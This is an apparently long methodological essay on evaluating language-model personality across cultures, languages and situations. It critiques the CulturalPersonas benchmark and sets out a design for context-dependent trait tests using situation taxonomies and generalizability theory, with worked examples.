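| Model D | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 3 | (1 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 1.5 |

A smaller distance means a closer match. Model D has the same average score as the people, but its distance from them is larger than model C's because its scores are too spread out.

Dey and colleagues tested the same models with the same prompts on TRAIT, BIG5-CHAT and three questionnaires. They scored answers to both TRAIT and BIG5-CHAT as 5 for high and 1 for low. They used all 1,000 TRAIT questions per trait but only about 100 scenes per trait from BIG5-CHAT.

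In a second experiment, the models wrote one or two sentences instead of choosing an option. A program scored each reply by which prewritten answers it most resembled. Human ratings of 540 replies correlated reasonably well with these scores, at 0.61 to 0.73.

### The gains over TRAIT and BIG5-CHAT

The table shows how much smaller the distance was with CulturalPersonas than with the other test, as a percentage averaged over the three models. A gain of 34% means that a distance of 1 on the other test would be 0.66 on CulturalPersonas.

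| Country | Real respondents | Over TRAIT, multiple choice | Over BIG5-CHAT, multiple choice | Over TRAIT, free text | Over BIG5-CHAT, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 661 | 26.1 | 22.0 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| India | 2,841 | 26.8 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Japan | 398 | 34.0 | 32.8 | 17.4 | 6.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 98 | 24.3 | 24.4 | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| South Africa | 927 | 30.0 | 32.9 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
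| United States | 212,625 | 16.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 4.2 |

CulturalPersonas does better in every comparison. Its gains are much smaller in free text, which Dey and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of expressing a trait without options to choose from. Free text is closer to what a chatbot does, so a developer should give these smaller gains more weight.

If TRAIT and BIG5-CHAT do badly because they assume American norms, they should do well in the United States. TRAIT does come closest there. But CulturalPersonas beats BIG5-CHAT by more in the United States than in Brazil, India or Saudi Arabia, so something other than culture must contribute to the gain.

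The breakdown by trait raises doubts about the reported gains. Dey and colleagues compare CulturalPersonas with five tests in six countries, which makes 30 multiple-choice comparisons. In all 30, the gain for openness is 0.5 to 1.4 points above the average gain for the five traits, and the gain for conscientiousness is 0.4 to 1.0 points above it. The gains for the other three traits range from 0.2% to 87.7%. Separate measurements are unlikely to stay this close to the average for two traits while varying so much for the other three. Dey and colleagues don't comment on this pattern. The data and code are public, and the gains are worth recalculating before anyone relies on them.

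### Other explanations for a closer match

Even if the figures are right, the answer format could explain part of the gain. GPT-4 Turbo's TRAIT score for conscientiousness was 92.6, which becomes 4.7 when high answers count as 5 and low ones as 1. With five options, the same model might choose the moderately high answer every time and score 4.0. If the human average were 3.6, CulturalPersonas would look far more accurate than TRAIT without any change in the model's behaviour.

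Longer tests also make simulated respondents more alike. The respondents for a country all have the same personality and differ only through the random draw of answers, and those differences largely cancel out over many questions. With two-option questions scored 1 and 5, the standard deviation of a respondent's average can't exceed 2/√*k* for *k* questions. The limit is 0.06 for TRAIT's 1,000 questions, far less than the variation among real people. It is 0.2 for the 100 questions in CulturalPersonas, so its simulated populations can be somewhat more lifelike for reasons unrelated to culture.

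Format can't be the whole explanation, because CulturalPersonas also outperformed the three questionnaires by 12.2 to 27.7%, and those have five options and mostly fewer questions. One of them was the 120-item IPIP-NEO, which the real respondents had filled in.

That result is hard to interpret because GPT-4o determined how outgoing an answer has to be to earn a 4 on CulturalPersonas, and a 4 there may not mean the same as a 4 on the IPIP-NEO. The models may match people better only because of where GPT-4o set the steps between scores. To rule this out, researchers would have to give both tests to the same people in each country, which Dey and colleagues did not do.

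The country prompt also makes the results harder to interpret. When Dey and colleagues removed it, the average distance for Brazil rose by 31.2%. The prompt had therefore reduced the distance by about 24%, nearly as much as replacing TRAIT with CulturalPersonas did. The prompt also improved the match on the other tests, with the smallest effect in the United States.

The two traditions in the prompt come from the same pool of norms that GPT-4o turned into scenarios. If Dey and colleagues drew two of the ten norms at random, the prompt names the norm behind about one scenario in five. Models get no such help on TRAIT, so running both tests without the prompt would be a fairer comparison.

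### The human yardstick

Dey and colleagues criticise questionnaires for failing to capture how people behave in real situations, but use questionnaire scores as the "ground truth" for a test of behaviour. A model that behaved exactly as Brazilians do could still score lower if Brazilians describe themselves inaccurately.

The respondents are also unusual in that they found an English-language website and spent about half an hour on it in return for feedback on their personality. The Saudi group has 98 respondents, so the standard error of its average is about 0.10 standard deviations. If country explains less than 2% of the variance, a typical country's average is less than 0.14 standard deviations from the overall average, so chance alone could hide or produce most of the Saudi group's difference. Kajonius and Mac Giolla left out countries with 1,000 respondents or fewer, a rule that would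 exclude four of the six groups here.

Since countries differ so little, a model could get a good result by answering like an average person from anywhere. A simple check is to compare the "Brazilian" answers with those of the Indian and Japanese respondents as well. If the answers matched those groups just as closely, the benchmark would have measured resemblance to people in general.

Some of the clearest evidence in the paper is about expression, which the distance can't measure. In a scene about upsetting a colleague in Japan, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it might "profusely apologize" when given TRAIT's version, and that it would "bow deeply" when given the CulturalPersonas version. The second reply sounds more Japanese, but both are highly agreeable and should get about the same score. The paper's case that CulturalPersonas elicits local expression therefore depends mostly on selected examples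 like this one.

### Norms, stereotypes and averages

McCrae and Terracciano distinguish three things that people may mean by the personality of a culture. Ethos is the character of its institutions and customs. National character is what people believe its typical member is like. Aggregate personality is the average of its members' actual traits. These can differ within the same culture. The Taliban banned music in Afghanistan, which suggests a culture closed to new experience, but many Afghans may have been very open to it.

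CulturalPersonas combines all three: its norms describe ethos, its prompt encourages the model to play a typical member of the culture, and its standard of comparison is aggregate personality. A norm such as the Japanese respect for punctuality may lead a model to play a very conscientious person, even though Japanese participants in the 56-nation study rated themselves unusually low on conscientiousness.

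Beliefs about national character are often wrong. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, a review, reports that Canadians' self-image is nearly the opposite of Americans'. But when people in both countries rated someone they knew well, the average profiles were the same. Ratings of northern and southern Italians also showed no trace of the stereotype that northerners are cold and southerners are warm.

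A good match with real averages could therefore be evidence against stereotyping. The risk of stereotyping is greater in the examples, where the researchers decide what looks authentic. They describe GPT-4o-mini's cheerful reply about a festival as closer to Brazilian sociability than Llama 3's hesitant one. But many Brazilians are shy, and a model that always portrayed Brazilians as exuberant would misrepresent them.

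Dey and colleagues answer some of these objections. They accept that country is a crude stand-in for culture, but note that most available data are sorted by country and that their own comparisons show differences between countries. They say other researchers can replace the academic articles with news or social media. They also warn against using the results to stereotype individuals. These replies are fair, but none addresses the use of self-reports as the standard of comparison or the overlap between the prompt and the scenes.

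Another limitation is that the benchmark tests whether a small model from 2024 can play a person from Saudi Arabia, while most companies want to know how their model treats customers when it has no assigned persona. A model could play a Saudi person well and still seem brusque to Saudi customers at a help desk in Riyadh.

### The same model in two languages

CulturalPersonas is entirely in English. Dey and colleagues chose this to separate the effect of culture from the effect of language, which makes sense in an experiment. But users in Tokyo will mostly write in Japanese, so a developer also needs to know how changing the language affects a model's scores.

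In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and English. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. One questionnaire was a 50-item Big Five test, and the others covered topics such as moral values and attitudes to social hierarchy.

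In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on extraversion and respect for authority, and lower on agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. The shift was smallest for GPT-5.4. People seem to change less between languages. McCrae and Terracciano cite at least six studies in which bilinguals took the same personality questionnaire in two languages. Scores on the two versions correlated strongly, and the averages showed only small, scattered differences.

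Part of the shift may come from unanswered questions. The instructions allowed a model to reply "N/A" when a statement had no stable equivalent for an AI. After up to five attempts per question, 17.16% of questions had no usable answer in English, compared with 9.48% in Chinese. Kimi K2 left 34.06% unanswered in English and 6.45% in Chinese, so its scores in the two languages are averages over different sets of questions. If a model skips "I am the life of the party" in one language and answers it in the other, its extraversion score can differ even if it answers every other question the same way.

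A model's answers nevertheless keep much of their pattern across languages, even when individual trait scores change. Shao and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a model from its answers in one language and tested it on answers in the other. It was right up to 78% of the time when trained on English and tested on Chinese, and up to 73% in the other direction, compared with 11% by chance. When it was trained and tested on the same set of languages, its accuracy was about 84%.

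These are self-reports, so the study can't show whether a model is less agreeable with Chinese users. Shao and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against assuming that a translated questionnaire measures the same thing as the original. The same caution would apply to TRAIT, since someone would have to translate both the scenes and the scoring key.

Such differences are hard to attribute to where a model comes from. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) selected models with Chinese and English backgrounds because their training text may carry different cultural preferences. But ChatGLM3-6B, DeepSeek and GPT-4o also differ in size, developer and training method, so a gap between them can't be attributed to language. Shao and colleagues compared three models from Chinese companies with six from elsewhere and found large differences within both groups,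 though they treat the comparison as exploratory.

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) examined written advice instead of questionnaire answers, using 600 questions about personal relationships and 12 languages. It rated the advice for features such as emotional expression, tentativeness and positive tone. Giving a model a cultural persona changed these features in different ways than having it write in the culture's language, and the effects varied substantially between models. These features aren't trait scores, but they affect how warm or assertive a reply seems. A developer preparing a launch in Japan should therefore test the model in Japanese, since telling it in English that it grew up in Japan may produce a different manner.

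## Designing a test of context-dependent traits

A test in the user's own language can still miss how a model's manner changes between kinds of conversation. To detect such changes, testers have to put several models through the same kinds of situation and repeat each kind often enough to tell a pattern from chance. They also have to make several design choices before testing begins, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the results.

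### Deciding what to measure

Testers should first decide whether they want to measure a model's default character or a persona. A bank that will run a model under its own system prompt should test it with that prompt, and a game studio that wants one model to play forty villagers should test it in those roles. Results for personas are a poor guide to the default character, because a persona can hold a model's behaviour almost fixed. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 play 1,667 Reddit users, each in three forums. With a fixed persona in the prompt, 91% of the variation in Big Five scores lay between users, so each simulated person behaved almost the same in every forum.

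Testers must next decide which behaviors count as the trait in each kind of situation. In a negotiation, an assertive model might name a price and hold to it. With a grieving user who has stopped eating, it might plainly tell them to see a doctor. Testers should write these behaviors down before they see any answers, or they will be tempted to pick the ones that fit the results.

Scoring a trait with the same list of behaviors in every situation is a common mistake. If the list for assertiveness includes only haggling behaviors, every model will look timid when it consoles someone, because consoling doesn't involve haggling.

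### Choosing the situations

TRAIT's mix of scenes depends on random draws from a knowledge graph. A test of context-dependent traits needs situation classes that someone has chosen on purpose, and psychologists' taxonomies of situations can help. One of them is DIAMONDS, by Rauthmann, Gallardo-Pujol and colleagues (2014), in *The Situational Eight DIAMONDS*. They derived its eight dimensions from a factor analysis of 89 descriptions of everyday situations. Rauthmann and Sherman (2016), in *Situation Change*, sum up each dimension as a question, roughly as follows:

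| Dimension | Question | A conversation that would score high |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Is there work to do? | A user has a report due at noon |
| Intellect | Does it take hard thinking? | A user wants to test an argument about free will |
| Adversity | Is someone under threat? | A landlord is trying to evict the user |
| Mating | Is it romantic or sexual? | A user wants help with a message to a date |
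| Positivity | Is it enjoyable? | A user is planning a birthday party |
| Negativity | Could it turn unpleasant? | A user is waiting for a biopsy result |
| Deception | Is mistrust an issue? | A customer's receipt looks forged |
| Sociality | Can people grow closer? | A user wants to make up with an old friend |

Every scene has a score on all eight dimensions. A refund dispute, for example, is high in duty and adversity, and sometimes in deception. Testers can have several people rate each draft scene on a short scale with one item per dimension, then group scenes with similar ratings into classes. A complaint about a hotel room and one about a late parcel would probably be in the same class, although they share almost no surface details. Grouping them is reasonable because *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* cites evidence that situations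 with similar characteristics evoke similar behaviour, whatever their surface details.

For assertiveness, the classes of situation might be negotiation, planning and consolation. Each class must give the model a chance to show the trait, and at least one should resemble the model's intended work. Rauthmann and Sherman also describe van Heck's older taxonomy, whose ten classes include interpersonal conflict, serving and trading. It may suit a customer service model better.

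Neither taxonomy was designed for chatbots, and a bank of test scenarios can probably leave out the Mating dimension. The dimensions may also need adjusting for other countries. *Integration of the DIAMONDS and CAPTION situation taxonomies* uses South Korean culture as the basis for merging DIAMONDS with a rival scheme.

Badly chosen classes of situations can hide the pattern that the test is meant to find. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, shows with made-up data that people can react very differently to individual situations while the averages for each class are identical. A model might haggle hard over prices but give way on every deadline, and its average for negotiation would then look moderate. Testers should check the results for each scene before averaging them.

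### Writing the scenes and repeating them

Every model should face every scene. If one model gets the harder negotiations, nobody can tell whether the model or the scenes produced the difference. Three kinds of repeat are useful:

- Another run of the same prompt reveals how much the answer varies through randomness in the output.
- Another wording of the same scene reveals whether the phrasing matters.
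- Another scene of the same class reveals whether the model reacts to refund disputes in general or only to one customer with a broken kettle.

Six classes of 20 scenes, with three wordings and three runs of each, give 1,080 answers per model. If that is too many, testers should cut runs before scenes. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 for repeated runs on coding problems, meaning a model's runs on the same problem mostly gave similar results. With correlations that high, even unlimited reruns would shrink the standard error of a model's average by only 3 to 23%, while doubling the number of problems would shrink it by 29%. The figures for personality scenes may differ, but adding scenes is still likely to reduce the error more than adding runs.

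A reworded scene must still measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* requires that variants keep the same task, inserted content, answer format and scoring.

Small additions to a prompt can have large effects. In a second experiment, Harry and Feng simulated a published survey of 829 Black adults in the United States about advertisements for a clinical trial. They checked whether six effects of trust in the healthcare system had the same direction as in the published results. Personas with a fixed level of trust matched five of the six, but they matched none when the researchers added one neutral sentence about the theme of the advertisement. Guessing would match three on average. A study with only one of these prompts could have concluded that personas reproduce the published effects or that they don't, depending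 on which prompt it used.

Irrelevant features of the wording should also be the same across classes. If the angry customers write in capitals and the grieving ones write gently, a model that copies the user's tone will seem to have a different character in each class. PTCBench (Yu et al.) had a similar problem because its instructions changed together with the life event.

The police scenes by Yost and colleagues, which varied in chosen features such as urgency, are a better example to follow. A psychologist and a patrol officer also reviewed 30 of them. An experienced complaints handler could review scenes set in a shop.

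### Dividing up the scores

Generalizability theory began as a way to study the reliability of tests. For a test of several models in several situations, it divides each score into five parts:

score = grand mean + model + situation + model-by-situation + error

Kriegmair and Wulff divided their word ratings in the same way, with words in place of situations. The model-by-situation effect, or interaction, makes a particular model score unusually high or low in a particular class of situations.

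Here are invented assertiveness scores for three models, as the percentage of assertive answers:

| | Negotiation | Planning | Consolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Model Q | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Model R | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The grand mean is 50. Subtracting it from the nine scores, squaring the differences and adding them up gives a total of 1,800.

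The models' averages differ from the grand mean by 10, 0 and −10. Each average covers three scores, so the models contribute 3 × (100 + 0 + 100) = 600 to the total sum of squares. All three situations average 50, so they contribute 0. The remaining 1,200 comes from the interaction between model and situation.

The interaction can also be calculated for each cell by subtracting the model's average and the situation's average from the score, then adding the grand mean. For model P in negotiation, this is 80 − 60 − 50 + 50 = 20.

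| | Negotiation | Planning | Consolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | +20 | 0 | −20 |
| Model Q | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Model R | −10 | 0 | +10 |

The squares add up to 1,200, as they should. Two thirds of the variation is therefore in the interaction.

A situation effect of zero means that the changes cancel out across the models, so the situation can still matter. Model P has the highest average and is the most assertive in negotiation, yet it is the least assertive of the three when it consoles someone. Doctors showed a similar pattern in *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, where their average scores in two simulated emergencies were nearly the same (5.9 and 5.6), but they ranked quite differently in each.

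These results don't even show that P is the most assertive model in general. Three models allow two independent comparisons, so the model effect has a mean square of 600/2 = 300. The interaction has (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 independent comparisons, so its mean square is 1,200/4, also 300. Because the two mean squares are equal, the models' averages differ no more than we would expect from the interaction alone. The order of the models could easily be different with three other classes.

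This conclusion applies if the three classes represent a larger range of situations. If a company cares only about these three, the averages summarize them fairly. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* is a tutorial on statistical models for both cases.

### Telling the interaction from noise

With only one score in each cell, the 1,200 could be a real interaction, noise or a mixture. Suppose the testers split the negotiation scenes into two sets. If P scores 82 on one and 78 on the other, its 80 is probably real. If it scores 100 and 60, the 80 depends mostly on which scenes they used. Both pairs average 80, so the testers can only tell them apart by having more than one score for the same class of scene.

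With few scenes per cell, sampling noise can produce a large interaction. If each scene gives a separate yes or no, the sampling variance of a percentage *p* is *p*(100 − *p*)/*n* for *n* scenes, which averages 2,300/*n* over the nine cells. Multiplying this average by the four independent comparisons gives the interaction that chance alone would produce. It is about 1,150 with eight scenes per cell, nearly the whole 1,200, and about 90 with 100 scenes. The real figure may be higher or lower because answers to similar scenes are not fully independent, so testers should estimate the noise from actual repeats.

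Too few repeats can also make noise look like stable differences. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* attributed 26 to 28% of variance to stable differences between writers, but it used only three posts from each. Suppose the writers did not differ and every post's score was noise with variance *v*. Averages of three posts would still vary, with a variance of *v*/3. Treating this as a difference between writers would give a share of (*v*/3) / (*v*/3 + *v*), or 25%. Harry and Feng applied a formula that corrects for this noise to the same data and found a share of only 1.3% for the Big Five, so the original figure was probably almost entirely noise.

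Once testers have estimated the variances, they can work out how many classes they need. The generalizability coefficient, G, is the share of the variance in models' averages that comes from general differences between the models:

G = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of classes)

Here the interaction variance includes the noise. If the model variance is 100 and the interaction variance is 300, G is 0.5 with three classes and 0.8 with twelve. In the example with P, Q and R, the estimated model variance is zero, so G is also zero.

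Researchers have begun to apply this method to language models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on four benchmarks, each in four scaffolds (the software around a model). The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the variance, and G was 0.25. Even with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds, the projected G is only 0.51. A single safety ranking would therefore depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. But the 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.88, because five models are too few to estimate how much models differ in general. A company choosing only between two particular models doesn't need that estimate and can compare them class by class.

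### Removing the scene

A model may pick the assertive answer because of the scene or because of how the answer is worded. Testers can find out which by giving the model the options without the scene.

*How "Situational" Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?* (Krumm, Lievens and colleagues, 2015) tested how much people's answers depend on the scenes that come with the questions. In one experiment, 436 students and employees took a 35-question teamwork test with four options per question, and about half of them never saw the scenes. People who saw the scenes averaged 20.6 points and those who didn't averaged 17.7, while guessing would earn about 9. The scene made no significant difference for 25 of the questions.

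A second experiment with pilots included questions about flying, teamwork and integrity. Across both experiments, 43% to 71% of questions showed no significant difference, depending on the test and the statistical threshold. Some of these scenes may have had effects too small to detect, but people still answered much of the test from general rules about what good colleagues do.

A test can be useful even if its scenes have little influence on responses. *The role of situations in situational judgment tests* (Schäpers, Mussel and colleagues, 2019) found that scores depended equally on personality with and without the scenes. Removing the scenes did not significantly affect how well scores predicted overall job performance, but it made them worse at predicting narrower outcomes, such as adapting to other people. A situational profile is a narrow prediction of this kind, so it needs scenes that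 influence responses.

Testers should calculate a language model's whole profile again without the scenes. If model P still picks the assertive option in 80% of the negotiation questions and 40% of the consolation ones, the options produced the difference, perhaps because the assertive options in the consolation questions sound ruder.

A stricter check is to use the same options for different scenes. For example, "say what you think should happen next" and "ask what the other person wants" could follow both a negotiation and a bereavement. However, shared options may reduce the effect of the scene, because Krumm and colleagues found that scenes tended to matter more when the options described actions specific to the context. A good test probably needs some questions with interchangeable options and some with context-specific ones.

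A model can also give an odd answer because it misunderstood the scene. In *Putting judging situations into situational judgment tests*, Rockstuhl, Ang and colleagues (2015) suggest asking people how they interpret a situation as well as how they would respond. Testers can ask a model in a separate conversation what the customer is feeling. If the model doesn't notice that the customer is in mourning, its brisk reply is weak evidence of low agreeableness.

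### Judging free replies

If the models write their own replies, a judge has to rate how assertive each reply is. A judge who sees only "I can't go below 400" may find it blunt, while one who knows it comes from a negotiation may find it ordinary. Both views are useful, so testers should show the scene to some judges and not to others.

A profile is most convincing when both groups of judges see it. If only the informed judges see it, they may be applying their own expectations about how people behave in negotiations, and if only the uninformed judges do, the topic's vocabulary may have misled them. Han and colleagues found this kind of disagreement between a classifier without context and an AI judge that knew the task. No judge should know which model or persona wrote the reply.

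The test needs more than one AI judge. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score the same texts and found that only about a third of the variance in scores came from the texts. Another third came from some models generally giving higher scores than others, and the rest came from other disagreements between the models. The texts accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores but only 13% in integrity scores. Judges are therefore likely to agree more on "offers a discount" than on "is agreeable", which is another reason to define the conduct precisely.

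### Checking that the profile repeats and predicts

The pattern should appear again with new scenes before anyone describes model P as assertive in negotiation and gentle in consolation. Testers can set aside half of the scenes in each class, calculate the interaction effects separately for each half, and correlate the two sets of effects. This method revealed children's if-then patterns at the summer camp.

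Three classes are too few for comparing profiles by correlation, because two random profiles would still correlate above 0.9 about one time in seven. With eight classes, that happens about one time in a thousand.

A profile that repeats on a multiple-choice test might not appear outside that test, so the next step is a longer task. Zhang and colleagues likewise moved from test questions to broader social tasks. For model P, the task might be a ten-turn conversation in each class. In the negotiation, a scripted seller could refuse the model's offer twice, and the testers could measure how much the model concedes.

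The scores from the test and the task must cover the same classes, because a profile can't be correlated with a single number. Lakey describes a study that did this with teaching. Students rated short videos of several instructors at the start of a semester and heard full lectures from them later. The first ratings predicted which instructors each student would find unusually effective, after accounting for how generously the student rated overall and how popular the instructor was overall.

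The profile should also predict behaviour better than the average does. In the example, the averages suggest that P will be the most assertive model in a long consolation, while the profile suggests that it will be the least assertive. If the averages predict behaviour in those conversations just as well, the profile isn't worth the extra trouble.

### Telling adaptation from instability

The different kinds of repeat help to explain why a model's behaviour changes:

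| What the testers see | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Answers change between runs of the same prompt | The model is unstable |
| Answers change when only the phrasing does | The model is sensitive to wording |
| All models change in the same way between classes | The models share a response to the situation |
| One model differs from the others in a class, and does so again with new scenes | The model has its own situational profile |

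Only the last two could be adaptation, and neither is enough to show it. For example, a model might show a stable but bad pattern of being curt with users who make spelling mistakes.

To argue that a model adapts to context, testers should first predict the direction of the change. For instance, people tend to become more conscientious when they have something to achieve, according to research that Han and colleagues cite. Testers can then change only the feature that should matter. Two customers might ask for the same refund in the same words, except that one cancelled a trip because of a funeral and the other because of a football match. If the model is gentler with the first customer, and this happens again with other bereavements, it is probably responding to the grief.

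The gentler reply is not necessarily the better one, and people who have been in that position are good judges of whether it is.

### Comparing models with people

Published studies give a rough idea of how much people vary. According to Lakey, Dutch and Italian students rated their own Big Five traits in many situations, and differences between people, differences between situations, and the interaction between person and situation each accounted for about 12% of the variance. In another Dutch study, which included ratings by peers, the shares were about 20%, 12% and 20%, respectively.

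These percentages are not a target for language models, because they depend on which participants and situations the researchers include. Testing three very similar models will produce a small model effect, and the situation effect will be large if the scenarios range from funerals to football matches. The students also described themselves, while a model in a scenario test gives advice or writes a reply.

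For a fair comparison, people and models should respond to the same scenes in the same format and be scored by the same judges. For a shop, the people should be experienced sales staff, and each should respond to every class of scene. Testers can then compare changes in points, such as how much less assertive staff and models are when consoling than when negotiating. This avoids dividing by standard deviations, which mean different things for people and models. As with CulturalPersonas, it is also worth checking whether the models resemble sales staff more than they resemble people in general.

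Noisy human data are a poor standard for judging simulations. Harry and Feng treat the 1.3% share for Reddit users as the real value and rate simulations by how close they come to it. But a language model produced the users' scores from two different analyses of each post, and the two versions of the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. The low share may therefore reflect poor measurement more than people's sensitivity to context. A program that produced random scores would have a share near zero, which is closer to the human figure than the best simulation's 28.5%.

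Harry and Feng guard against this by also checking whether each simulated person deviates from the average in the same situations as the real one. The correlation was close to zero for all three of their methods, including the one designed to let the persona change with the context, so by this measure none of them reproduced individual people.

### Reporting the results

A report on a model's assertiveness should include:

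- the score for each class, the number of scenes and the margin of error (a score of 80 from 100 independent scenes has a standard error of 4 points)
- the average over all classes, with the weight of each class
- the variance for models, situations, interaction and error, and G for the number of classes in the test
- the correlation between the profiles from the two halves of the scenes
- the scores without the scenes
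- how well the profile predicted the longer task, compared with the average
- the model version, system prompt, temperature, answer format and judges, and the share of invalid answers

Adding scenes doesn't remove the effects of choices such as temperature or scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends reporting how much the result changes under other choices. For a personality test, this could mean a second table of scores using another temperature or judge.

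Readers can use the class scores to calculate an average weighted for their own use. Suppose a support line's conversations will be 10% negotiation, 20% planning and 70% consolation. Model P would score 0.1 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 48, while Q would score 56 and R 46. Q would be the most assertive model there, although P has the highest average in the test.
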